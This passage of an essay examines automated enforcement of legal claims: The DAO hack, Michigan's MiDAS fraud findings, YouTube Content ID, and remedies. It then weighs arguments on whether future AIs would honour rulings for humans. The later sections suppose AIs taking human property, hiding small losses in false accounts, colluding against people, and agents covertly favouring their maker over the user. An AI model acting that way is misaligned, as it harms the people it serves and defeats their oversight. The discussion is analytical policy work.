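The best-known case of a smart contract going wrong is The DAO, an investment fund set up in 2016 on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. The fund had no managers in the usual sense. Investors exchanged ether for voting tokens and were to vote on which projects the program would pay. By the end of May it had raised about 12 million ether, roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence, worth around 150 million dollars.

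Investors who disagreed with the majority could leave with their share of the ether. The program that handled this paid the investor before reducing her balance. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be another program, which runs as soon as the money arrives. An attacker wrote one that requested the same payment again at that point. The DAO's program had not yet reduced the balance, so it paid again. An investor with 100 ether who collected the payment 30 times would receive 3,000. Programmers call this flaw reentrancy, and they can prevent it by reducing the balance before making the payment.

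Programmers were already discussing this kind of flaw in public that June. Five days before the attack, the start-up that wrote most of the code announced that no DAO money was at risk.

On 17 June 2016, the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth 50 to 60 million dollars. Nobody could switch the program off, because its programmers had given no one that power. Volunteers eventually used the same flaw to move the remaining ether out of reach of other thieves. The attacker's ether had gone into a copy of the fund with the same rules, which happened to prevent withdrawals for several weeks. That left time to argue about what to do.

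People who wanted to reverse the theft argued that no investor had meant to hand the fund to a stranger, and that the attacker hadn't yet been able to spend any of the money. They also worried about one thief owning more than 4% of a young currency. Some of them had money in the fund themselves. Opponents pointed to The DAO's own terms, under which the code prevailed over any description of it in ordinary language. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker claimed the ether on this basis and threatened to sue anyone who interfered. Other opponents had no sympathy for the attacker but feared setting a precedent that governments or large investors could use to press for other reversals.

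The attacker's argument is weaker than it sounds. In *Quoine*, the Singapore judges upheld trades at an absurd price because the programmer had not expected the other side's mistake or set out to profit from it, whereas whoever attacked The DAO had done both. The fear of a bad precedent is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on what the attacker deserved.

Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the software that moved the ether into a refund program. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, about 87% of the vote favoured this, but the voters held only around a twentieth of all ether. On 20 July most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers switched to the new version, and investors could get their money back. A minority continued with the old record, now called Ethereum Classic, in which the attacker kept the coins. Such a split is called a hard fork.

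So people could override the code, but only if enough of those who ran the computers agreed. No court was involved. In November 2017 someone accidentally disabled a program that held more than 500,000 ether belonging to other people, worth about 150 million dollars at the time. The owners asked for a similar rescue, but a vote in 2018 went against them and they never got the ether back. A tenant who lost 1,200 dollars to a faulty sensor would have no chance of such a rescue.

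### Taking the money first

Governments and companies that already control the money can enforce by code without a blockchain. They can use an enforcement-first arrangement, in which the penalty or transfer happens at once and the affected person has to complain afterwards to undo it. This has some appeal when most claims are sound, because it is cheap and gives debtors no time to hide their money.

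Michigan's unemployment agency enforced its fraud rules by code, using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS searched benefit recipients' records for discrepancies, sent out questionnaires and decided by fixed rules who had committed fraud. It then started collection, including by taking people's tax refunds and part of their wages. Failing to return the questionnaire, or choosing certain multiple-choice answers, could be enough for a fraud finding, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The law at the time added a 400% penalty, so someone overpaid $3,000 would owe $15,000, plus interest.

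Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, an error rate of 93%.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) describes a later, larger review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed on to an investigator. Having a person involved may have helped, though the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a terrible error rate.

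Some people still owed money after a reversal. Most of the people the agency cleared had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. The woman in the example would still have owed $3,000, but not the other $12,000. In other cases the agency had attributed people's quarterly wages to weeks when they weren't working, much as Robodebt did with annual income.

People won back their money slowly. In 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. That July, Karl Williams of Lansing said the state was still taking part of his wages, according to Michigan Public's *"Harsh result" state says* (2017).

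A group action began in 2015. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded people affected in the first 17 months (State of Michigan, 2022). In 2022 the court allowed those people to seek damages too, and the state agreed to pay 20 million dollars (State of Michigan, 2022). A judge gave final approval to the settlement, which covered about 3,200 people, in January 2024. Their lawyer told Bridge Michigan (2024) that they would all get back more than they had lost. MiDAS had produced the disputed findings in 22 months, and settling the case took more than eight years after that.

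YouTube's Content ID takes much less from each person but does so far more often. Record labels, film studios and other copyright owners give YouTube copies of their works, and the system compares every uploaded video with them. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, tracks its audience or takes its advertising revenue for the owner, depending on what the owner chose in advance. Owners choose to take the revenue for over 90% of claims.

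In 2025, 4,454 copyright owners made 2,502,941,368 claims through YouTube's Content ID system, or about 79 a second, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. Those who lost and appealed won 75% of their appeals. In 10,698 cases, the owner had to go to court to keep the video down, and fewer than 1% of these led to a lawsuit.

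The copyright owner who made the claim is also the first to decide the dispute. The owner can uphold the claim or release it, and YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* says the claim expires if the owner does nothing for 30 days. The uploader then counts as the winner. So some of the 67.42% may have won against valid claims because the owners didn't respond.

### Few complaints, many errors

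Nobody disputed 99.49% of Content ID's claims, but that doesn't show those claims were correct. In an invented example, a tax office carries out a million automatic seizures in a year, and 2% of them, or 20,000, are wrong. Of the people whose property was wrongly seized, 5% object and all 1,000 of them win, which leaves the other 19,000 errors uncorrected.

If nobody else objects, the office can truthfully say that 99.9% of its seizures went undisputed. It could say exactly the same in very different circumstances:

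| Seizures that are wrong | Share of people wrongly hit who object | Objections | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (2,000) | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2% (20,000) | 5% | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| 10% (100,000) | 1% | 1,000 | 99,000 |

The number of objections is the number of errors multiplied by the share that people object to. Without knowing that share, the office cannot work out the number of errors. It could reduce the number of objections by making its form longer. To measure the error rate, it would have to check seizures at random, including undisputed ones. In a sample of 1,000, it should find about two errors in the first case, 20 in the second and 100 in the third.

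MiDAS is close to a real version of this. People appealed 4,955 fraud findings, only about 7% of the total. When the agency later checked the other 93%, it reversed about 70% of them, so an official who had taken silence for agreement would have been wrong about most of them.

Nobody has done such a check on all of Content ID's claims. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes in 2025. If every undisputed claim was correct, at most 0.35% of all claims were wrong. If undisputed claims were wrong as often as uploaders won their disputes, about 1.7 billion claims would have been wrong. The true figure is probably well below that, since people are more likely to dispute a claim they think is wrong, but we can't tell from the dispute rate how far below.

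People have several reasons not to dispute a wrong claim. A video might earn only three dollars. An uploader who keeps fighting also risks a "copyright strike" against her channel, and three strikes can close it. Pixel Envy's *YouTube's Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* quotes the digital rights group EFF, which argues that creators depend on YouTube so heavily that they give up the revenue rather than endanger their accounts. EFF campaigns against copyright filters, so it is not neutral, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

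Better evidence comes from an experiment in *Out of Tune?*, in which Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand private videos to see which ones YouTube's Content ID would claim. It claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have claimed. The researchers found the matching technology advanced and mostly blamed YouTube's rules on who may use the system, along with people who claim music they don't own. The experiment shows that errors are common on at least some kinds of video, but not that 45% of all claims are wrong, because the researchers deliberately included music that nobody had a right to claim.

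### Getting the money back

Once a program has taken money from the wrong person, there are roughly four ways to limit or repair the damage.

| Method | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled trades | An exchange or court treats the transaction as if it had never happened | The money may already have gone to someone innocent |
| Pause function | Someone with the right key stops the program | It returns nothing that the program has already taken |
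| Escrow | A neutral party holds the money until the time to object has passed | It delays payment to people who are owed the money |
| Compensation | Whoever was responsible pays for the loss later | The person has to find, sue and collect from whoever was responsible |

Stock exchanges cancel trades when prices are plainly absurd. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and a few shares in large companies sold for a penny. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their level moments earlier. The cancellations were quick and predictable, but someone who had sold at 59% below the earlier price got nothing back. An exchange has to reserve this power in advance. Quoine lost in court after cancelling trades that its own terms described as irreversible.

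A pause function would probably have saved most of The DAO's money. But whoever controls the pause can also stop payments that are due. If the company could pause the pensioner's smart contract, it could stall her payments, as it could before she had the contract. It would be safer to give control to a neutral party, or to have the pause expire after a week unless a court extends it.

Escrow helps most when people might not notice a mistake at once, provided it holds the money long enough. YouTube holds a video's advertising revenue during a dispute and pays it to the winner. If the uploader disputes the claim within five days, YouTube holds the revenue starting from the day of the claim, but if she takes longer, it holds only the revenue starting from the day she disputes it. An uploader who checks her account once a month can therefore lose the earlier revenue even if she wins.

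How much harm escrow does depends on how soon the recipient needs the money. If the pensioner's 400 dollars sat in escrow for 30 days, she would lose about 1.64 dollars in interest at 5% a year, but if she needed the money for rent, she could lose her flat. Escrow therefore suits fines better than wages, since a government can easily wait a month for a fine. Some proposals go further and require a delay before any irreversible act.

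Compensation is the only one of the four that can help with harm that has already spread, such as an eviction after the state took someone's wages. It can also give the operator a reason to prevent errors, but only if the amounts are high enough. If the invented tax office wrongly takes 200 dollars from each of 20,000 people and repays only the 1,000 who object, it keeps 3.8 million dollars. For its payments to match the total loss, it would have to pay each objector 4,000 dollars, or 20 times what she lost. Courts rarely award anything close to that. Finding and repaying the other 19,000 without waiting for complaints would be fairer and probably cheaper for the office.

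### A legal duty to build in a stop

The European Union already requires some smart contracts to have an off switch. Article 36 of its Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, covers smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these contracts must have strong access controls, keep records of their transactions and code, match the agreement, and include a way to terminate or interrupt them safely. The duties fall on whoever sells applications that use such contracts, or deploys the contracts for others.

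This would not help the tenant or the pensioner, because their contracts aren't about sharing data. Even where the article applies, it is mainly about preventing further accidental transactions. It gives no right to reverse earlier ones, and it doesn't give the person who loses money control of the off switch.

The article may be deleted, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing these requirements as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the AI amendments that entered into force in July 2026. The Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, supports the deletion because it considers the provision "impracticable". The objection is serious for blockchains like Ethereum, where an author may have no control over a program after releasing it. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* interprets the proposal as less drastic,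 with common technical standards replacing the current requirements.

The European Parliament (2026) was still considering the deletion in a committee opinion in June. In July the law firm Greenberg Traurig said the draft of the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, could still change. Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a new text, Article 36 remains law.

### Would perfect enforcement be a good thing?

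In the errors described so far, a program enforced something the person did not owe. Kolt objects even to automatic enforcement that makes no mistakes, which he calls "perfect enforcement", a phrase from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. He expects it would probably worsen people's relationship with the law.

Kolt worries most that if AI agents punished every breach of an unjust law, people could no longer protest the law by breaking it together. His example is agents that police online conversation with "ruthless efficiency and zeal", and he fears that authoritarian governments would use them to silence opponents.

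Perfect enforcement would also make laws harder to reform. Many countries used to punish sex between men, and attitudes changed partly because men broke those laws and their neighbours came to know them. If the police had caught every one of them the first time, far fewer people would have met a gay couple living an ordinary life. Test cases also often start when someone breaks a law. If a program makes the breach impossible, instead of punishing it, there is no defendant to challenge the law in court.

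Mercy also depends on someone who can decide not to act. A bailiff may give a family another week when he finds a sick child at home. A programmer can write exceptions for hardship into the code, but only for kinds of hardship that someone foresaw.

A good reply to all this is that patchy enforcement often favours the strong. A police officer's mercy may go mostly to people who remind him of himself. Companies with lawyers collect debts from people who never respond to the lawsuit, while a person owed 400 dollars by a company usually lets it go. For the pensioner, imperfect enforcement means she doesn't get paid, and she has little to gain from preserving the company's freedom to break its contract.

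But automating enforcement has not reliably fixed this imbalance. Bechtold and colleagues found that Content ID protected the music of major labels more effectively than that of independent ones, and they warn that neutral technology can increase existing differences in power. The system may divert revenue from the videos of a musician without a large label to other claimants, while missing other people's use of her songs. AI systems may therefore not deliver the perfect enforcement that both sides of the debate are arguing about, and could instead enforce the law fully against some people while doing very little to enforce the rights of others.

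The two arguments are easier to reconcile if it matters who is paying whom. Kolt's examples involve a state punishing individuals, while the pensioner wants an organisation to pay what it promised. If a program wrongly takes 400 dollars from a large company and pays it to her, the company can absorb the loss, and it has accountants who will notice and lawyers who can object. She may go short of food if the program wrongly takes the same amount from her, and she may well be among the 95% who never complain. It makes sense to let code move money at once when a mistake would fall on the party better able to complain, and to require a hearing before it takes money from someone like her.

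## Why stronger AIs would or would not honour a ruling for a human

A bailiff can take a company's goods because the police will help him if the company resists. Suppose the pensioner wins her 400 dollars, but AI agents run the company, and other AI systems run its bank and most of the police. She would then need some of those systems to carry out the ruling. Even if a smart contract paid her, AIs that controlled the computers running it could undo the payment by switching to different software, as people did to undo the theft from The DAO.

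If developers can build AIs that want to obey courts, a person who wins a ruling has little to fear. The harder case is an AI that doesn't care about her. Some writers argue that even such an AI would have selfish reasons to respect her rights, but others disagree.

### One law for humans and AIs

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson asks readers to imagine having to choose another country to retire in. They would look for low prices, people they like and protection from theft, and would hardly care how the inhabitants answered a survey about their values. He thinks people should judge future robots the same way. Once robots are far more capable than humans, people will have few skills to sell and will live off what they own. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to humans, he expects our "retirement income" to buy a comfortable life.

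*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that we would be far better off with AIs that wanted us to be happy than with AIs that merely traded with us. That seems right, but law could still help if developers fail to give AIs such values.

Hanson assumes that AIs will need laws among themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One AI might get far enough ahead to control the world by itself, or several might merge or build a single successor to pursue their combined goals. They call it a hard question, but think that a plan for human safety should not depend on AIs struggling to cooperate.

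Hanson's argument also depends on the AIs' law covering humans. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could take human property and still be completely reliable in its dealings with other AIs, just as nobody calls a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his own barn. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and control of all the big decisions. Few people would expect the mice to stay in charge, even though nobody could say on which day the humans would take over.

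The mice are a weaker comparison than the hen, because a mouse has no idea that it owns anything. Humans can sign contracts, complain and sue, and they will probably have done business with AIs for years before AIs become much stronger. This shows that AIs could include humans in their law, but they would still need a reason to.

### The fear of being next

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, another reply to Hanson, describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit enough allies to outweigh everyone else, and each person he approaches may report him. Even robbers who are sure to win have a reason to hold back, because their success would teach everyone that robbing a minority works, and they may belong to the next minority to be robbed.

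Assadi builds on the same idea in *The case for AI property rights*. The property in Alaska is worth about a trillion dollars, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. He thinks they leave it alone mainly because other owners would fear they were next, and people would stop working and investing. His main evidence is Soviet Russia, which tried to abolish most private property between 1918 and 1921. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the confiscations can't have caused all of the decline.

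Assadi concludes that governments should let capable AIs earn wages and own property, so that they have something to lose. He imagines a future with weak, medium and strong AIs, in which humans no longer produce anything. If the strong AIs took the humans' property, the weak ones would be alarmed, because newer AIs will one day make them useless too, leaving them, like the humans, with savings but nothing to sell.

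**There have to be many AIs.** Assadi accepts that an AI that could do everything itself would have no reason to worry about other owners. He gives a 5% to 10% chance to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. In the interview, he also puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5% to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are personal guesses, and he works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

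**The AIs have to expect to become obsolete.** Filan suggested that AIs might keep upgrading themselves instead, or that progress might end with AIs nobody could improve on. Assadi replied that tastes and ways of organising companies would still change, so today's best AI could be the wrong one tomorrow. He added that even AIs with no reason to fear obsolescence might need workers that did. Suppose the strongest AIs do 60% of the work and weaker ones do 40%. If the weaker ones went on strike after seeing humans robbed, the strongest could lose more from the strike than they had gained from the robbery. Filan answered that the strongest could seize the weaker AIs' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first, and neither could settle the question.

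**Robbing humans has to look like a precedent for robbing AIs.** An AI that sees humans robbed might conclude that the strong rob anyone who is useless, and worry that it could be robbed too. But if it concludes that they rob only humans, it has nothing to worry about. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* admits that a clear line between humans and AIs makes robbing humans look like a special case. The line also helps the robbers find one another, because everybody can guess who will be on which side. The essay recommends blurring it with many kinds of AI and human-AI mixtures, and above all applying the same laws to everyone.

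Assadi's history gives some support to the objection. President Andrew Jackson's government drove the Cherokees off their land even though they had treaties and had taken up modern farming. Assadi considers this irrational, because tribes further west learned not to trust American offers and fought harder. Breaking the promise did harm the government, but other tribes were the ones who lost trust. White Americans went on buying land, presumably because they didn't think they would be next.

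Assadi's better example is Amazon and a man who sells ice cream on the beach. The man couldn't explain how Amazon works or defend himself against it, but Amazon doesn't take his cart. The two have always lived under the same property law, and Assadi hopes the same will be true of humans and AIs. Filan pointed out that people kill pigs without worrying that stronger beings will do the same to them. Assadi replied that few people have thought about such beings, whereas AIs will know from the start that better AIs are coming.

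**The case for stronger AIs honouring a ruling for a human assumes that AIs find it hard to agree among themselves.** Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to inspect each other's minds, or to build a third AI that they all trust. People couldn't take part in such agreements, because they wouldn't know how to design that AI or tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. Assadi answers that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in an AI they built together. He may well be right that coordination problems will persist, but AIs that disagree about most things could still agree to ignore rulings for humans.

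The point about humans is harder to answer, and it applies even if AIs never conspire. Suppose the company offers to swap the pensioner's 1% for a share in a fund managed by an AI it calls neutral. If she can't tell whether the AI is neutral, she could sign away everything she is owed.

Even when robbery is irrational for each AI, one might still try it. Filan wondered what would happen if each had a 0.5% chance of taking some human property, and if a first robbery made others more likely. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one robbery is about 63% (1 − 0.995^200). Assadi agreed this was somewhat concerning, but thought the other AIs might police such robberies.

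### What people can still sell

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to own property, make contracts and sue. But they expect peace to come from trade. Humans and AIs can't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. Humans and AIs can make smaller bargains that a court can enforce, such as exchanging computing time for a vaccine.

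They explain why with a simple game. The numbers stand for how much each side gains:

| | The AI attacks | The AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People trade** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3 each, and they can trade again |

A successful attack gains far more than a single exchange, but it ends the game, so no further exchanges are possible. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than an attack would have gained. An AI that expects to trade for that long does better by leaving people alone and paying what it owes them.

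If the AI expects people to attack, it still does better by attacking first, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. So trade makes peace possible in this model but doesn't guarantee it. The calculation also ignores discounting, the lower value of gains that are distant or uncertain. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange had a 0.1% chance of being the last, the AI could expect only 1,000 exchanges, worth 3,000, and would gain more by attacking. In this example, trade is better for the AI only if that chance is below 0.06%. An AI that thought people would soon have nothing to offer might estimate a much higher chance.

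There is evidence that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein note that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But both sides in these studies were human, and neither was close to making the other's work worthless.

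People might have work to sell even if AIs were better at everything. A lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose 500 dollars in fees. She is better off paying an accountant 300 dollars, even though he needs a full hour. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI might likewise hire people to look after its servers so that it could use its computing time for something more valuable.

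Whether a stronger AI would gain by hiring people depends on what it is short of. People don't need computer chips to live, so an AI with too few chips could gain by hiring them. But people do need energy, and if energy is scarce, an AI that can do a job with less of it than a person would rather do the job itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They agree that AIs might trade with people for their resources alone, but only until the AIs had acquired the useful ones. After that, Salib and Goldstein's argument fails unless human work is still worth something.

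Assadi rejects that requirement. In his view, people could live entirely off what they own, because robbing them would still frighten other owners. The difference matters to the pensioner because she sells nothing. Repeated trade therefore gives the company's AI no reason to pay her. It might still pay to protect its reputation with people who work for it, but only if they would hear that it had cheated her.

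### Losses that alarm nobody

All these arguments are mainly about open robbery. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* mentions in passing that it isn't hard to steal subtly from minorities "under the guise of justice", but that giving up the guise altogether is harder. The argument below extends this point, and none of these writers makes it.

A loss alarms other owners only if they hear about it, see it as theft and think it could happen to them. If AIs took all the property in Alaska, owners everywhere would hear about it that day. But if the pensioner's payments are 400 dollars short, even she may not find out, because she can check only a tiny fraction of the entries, and any false one she finds will look like a bookkeeping mistake. An AI that can check all ten million entries in a second has no reason to expect the same treatment, because false entries work only against owners who can't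 check them.

Fear of precedent could therefore protect people against confiscation while leaving them exposed to small losses. If a billion people each lost $400 a year, the total would be $400 billion, and it could stay hidden as long as each person saw only their own account.

Weaker AIs may be unable to check the accounts of stronger ones, so they would want honest bookkeeping for their own sake. If they got it through a rule that applied to all accounts, people would benefit too. A company that cheated a billion people would also have to hide it from any AI that might gain by exposing it, such as a competitor that wanted its customers. The protection therefore probably depends on who can see the records. Cheating people is risky if the same agents can inspect both human and AI accounts, but it may be quite safe for the company if human accounts are kept separately or in a form that only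 the company reads.

### Losing property lawfully

People could also lose what they have without anyone breaking the law. Hanson noted that citizens of a democracy might worry about immigrants who could vote to overturn the law under which they prosper. AIs with votes could take people's wealth through taxes. Suppose they passed a 10% annual tax on everything people and AIs own. The law would treat everyone identically, and no court could call the tax theft. A retired man with 100,000 dollars in savings that grow by 4% a year would have about 52,000 dollars left after ten years, even if he spent none of it. An AI that started with the same amount and earned 20% a year would have about 216,000 dollars.

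One reply is that AIs would hesitate to tax people so heavily that their property rights became worthless, because stronger AIs could later do the same to them. Salib and Goldstein discuss the reverse case, in which human governments impose such taxes on AIs. They point out that foreign companies and non-citizens mostly can't vote in the United States, yet the government doesn't tax them into ruin, because it would lose the benefits of doing business with them. The same incentive would protect people only while AIs benefited from doing business with them. Denying AIs the vote would stop them from passing such taxes, at least while human lawmakers controlled the law, but Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should have political rights.

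The retired man might protect himself by investing in whatever earns 20%. Some people expect humans to stay in charge of an AI economy this way, by owning its capital. The history of Europe's landed aristocracy is a reason to doubt it. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and dominated politics, so they seemed well placed to own the factories and railways too. Within 100 to 200 years they had lost most of their power, often without violence. Much of the growth was in new businesses that outsiders found hard to judge or buy into, and the people running them knew far more about them than investors did. AI companies could be even harder for human investors to understand.

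Even small yearly losses would add up. If people started out owning everything and lost 1% of their share to AIs each year, they would own about 37% after a century (0.99^100). They might still be much richer than people are today, because the economy would have grown. Many descendants of aristocrats are still wealthy, and all of them have better medicine than their ancestors did. But a smaller share would probably give people less influence over courts and lawmakers.

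A right can lose its value in the same way. If customers leave the pensioner's company for a new one, she is still entitled only to 1% of the old company's revenue. She might end up with nothing even if every court upheld her contract and every payment was correct.

### The Native American trust accounts

Hundreds of thousands of Native Americans have already had to rely on a much stronger party, the US government, which recognised their rights, held their money and kept the only records. Under a system Congress set up in 1887, the government kept legal title to land it had allotted to individual Native Americans. It collected the rent and the income from timber, oil and minerals, and was supposed to pass the money on to them.

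In 1996 account holders sued for a proper accounting, in the case that became *Cobell v. Salazar*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012), the government conceded that it didn't know how many accounts there were or how much most of them should contain. The Treasury had let officials destroy documents more than six years and seven months old. Heirs had divided the land with each generation, until 58,000 plots had more than 1.4 million separate interests, many of them tiny.

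The account holders won an early victory in 1999, when Judge Royce Lamberth ruled that the government had breached its duties to them. In September 2003 he ordered a full accounting and barred the government from relying on statistical samples for the land accounts. A month later Congress suspended the government's duty to carry out the accounting, because the work might cost more than $6 billion. When the suspension ended, Lamberth issued the order again. An appeals court overturned the order and, in 2006, removed him from the case for bias.

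His successor, James Robertson, decided in 2008 that a proper accounting was impossible with the money Congress had provided. The government had credited only 77% of what it collected to individual accounts. The plaintiffs put the shortfall at $3.6 billion, and wanted another $43.4 billion for the government's gains from keeping it. The government replied that some of the other 23% had never belonged to individuals, because it also handled money for tribes and deposits from companies bidding for leases. Robertson found that $455.6 million was missing. In 2009 the appeals court rejected his conclusion that an accounting was impossible, and told the lower court to get the best one possible with the available money.

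The two sides settled that December. JURIST's *Obama administration announces $3.4 billion Indian Trust settlement* (2009) reports that about 500,000 people had a stake in the case. The settlement set aside about $1.4 billion for account holders and $2 billion to buy up small interests in land. Each person with a claim to an accounting would get $1,000 for it, regardless of how much their account should have held, and others would get at least $500. In return, they gave up their claims for past mismanagement. Congress took a year to approve the deal, and the appeals lasted until November 2012, 16 years after the case began. JURIST's *Federal appeals court orders Interior Department to account in Indian Trust case* (2009) quotes a statement from the plaintiffs' side that tens of thousands of beneficiaries had already died without receiving an accounting.

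The judges in this case agreed that Native Americans had a right to their money, which nobody openly denied, and ruled for them more than once. But the losing side controlled the budget for carrying out the rulings and had not kept the records that would have shown what it owed. A company that had to pay for its own audit would be in a similar position toward the pensioner.

The case also fits the idea that hidden losses don't alarm other owners. The accounts were unreliable for decades, and other Americans went on trusting their banks. But the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have recognised broad powers for Congress over Native American property. Other owners may therefore have felt safe because a different body of law applied to them, not because the losses were hard to see. That would be a reason to worry about any legal system with separate rules for humans and AIs.

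The comparison is also weaker because the government's failures owed a lot to bad record-keeping, and a single case can't show what a capable AI would do on purpose. An AI company would probably have complete records, so a full accounting might cost very little if it agreed to provide one, but false records might be much harder to detect.

The plaintiffs also had help from people with power over the government. Congressional committees began investigating the accounts in 1988, and Congress passed a law in 1994 that confirmed the government's duty to keep them properly. Barack Obama promised during his election campaign to resolve the case, and when he took office he told his Cabinet to settle it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. settles Indian trust account lawsuit*. An AI that didn't need human votes, money or work would face no such pressure, unless people had other leverage, such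 as AI advocates strong enough to deter it from cheating.

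## Having an AI act for a person

The pensioner could have software read the ten million entries a day that no person can. An AI advocate is an AI system that watches, negotiates or litigates for one person and is meant to serve only that person's interests. If one cost her 20 dollars a month, it would pay for itself over a year by recovering 240 dollars, or 60% of the 400 dollars the company owes her. It could also monitor her rent and phone bill.

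| Step | What the advocate would do | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | Read her contract, work out what the company owes each month, and compare that with its sales | Records that the company doesn't control |
| Blaming | Trace the shortfall to particular missing sales and rule out other explanations | A way to find out who is legally responsible for the agent that keeps the books |
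| Claiming | Send the demand the same day, with the evidence, and keep track of deadlines | A company that accepts claims from software |
| Ruling | File the case, answer the company's arguments, and check the facts and citations in the decision | Permission to act for her before the tribunal |
| Enforcement | Ask the court to collect the money, and watch next month's payment | Officials or programs that carry out the ruling |

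An AI advocate makes each legal step cheaper but doesn't give a person any new rights. If a company won't open its bank records, the advocate can ask for them a thousand times a day and be refused every time. If everyone has an advocate, the courts get more claims and longer queues.

### Whom the agent works for

Companies already sell AI agents that shop and book for people, but a competent agent may not be loyal to its user. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a user who wants an item for less than 500 dollars. The agent finds one seller offering it for 425 dollars and another for 450, and buys from the more expensive seller because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The price is within the user's budget, and she doesn't know that she has overpaid by 25 dollars.

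In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) call this kind of system a platform agent. They expect most people to end up with one, because the companies that dominate search, shopping and social media already have the users, the data and a reason to defend their position. They propose "agent advocates" instead, which would represent only the user and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

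Kapoor and his co-authors think this would take a good deal of public help. Advocates would need capable AI models that anyone can download, since a company that rents out its model can change the terms, and affordable computing power to run them. Competition regulators would have to stop platforms from blocking users' agents. Each agent would carry a credential linking it to a person or company responsible for what it does. Agents would make deals through clearinghouses, independent services that look for fraud and collusion and offer some redress. Kapoor and his co-authors admit that earlier attempts to reduce the platforms' power have often failed, and that a company that starts by building advocates may later switch to platform agents.

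The most ambitious version is in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* by Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. The paper starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap. A family whose child has asthma might have an agent that charges diesel lorries a fee to enter their street. The lorry's agent would compare the fee with the cost of a detour and choose whichever was cheaper. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately band together and name a single price.

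The same kind of coalition could help 1,000 investors who have each lost 400 dollars, provided their contracts allow it. But Krier's agents still need courts. If the haulage company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, he relies on the state to make it pay, so his proposal works only if the ruling and enforcement steps already do. He also acknowledges that the outcome depends on what rights and how much money each person starts with. For example, a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute for very little because he needs cash now.

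Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products for consumers, have a more modest joint project called *Loyal Agents*. It builds prototypes of agents that act in the consumer's interest even when money or identity is involved. Consumer Reports already runs Permission Slip, a service that acts as people's authorised agent, and plans to test benchmarks for loyalty. Such benchmarks would be useful because all these proposals need a way to tell whether an agent is loyal.

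### One more thing she can't check

A person who can't tell whether a ruling or a set of accounts is right may also be unable to tell whether her AI advocate has served her well. Suppose the advocate reports that the company's books are in order. The report may be right, the advocate may have missed errors, or the advocate's maker may have a deal with the company. She gets the same message and the same payment in all three cases.

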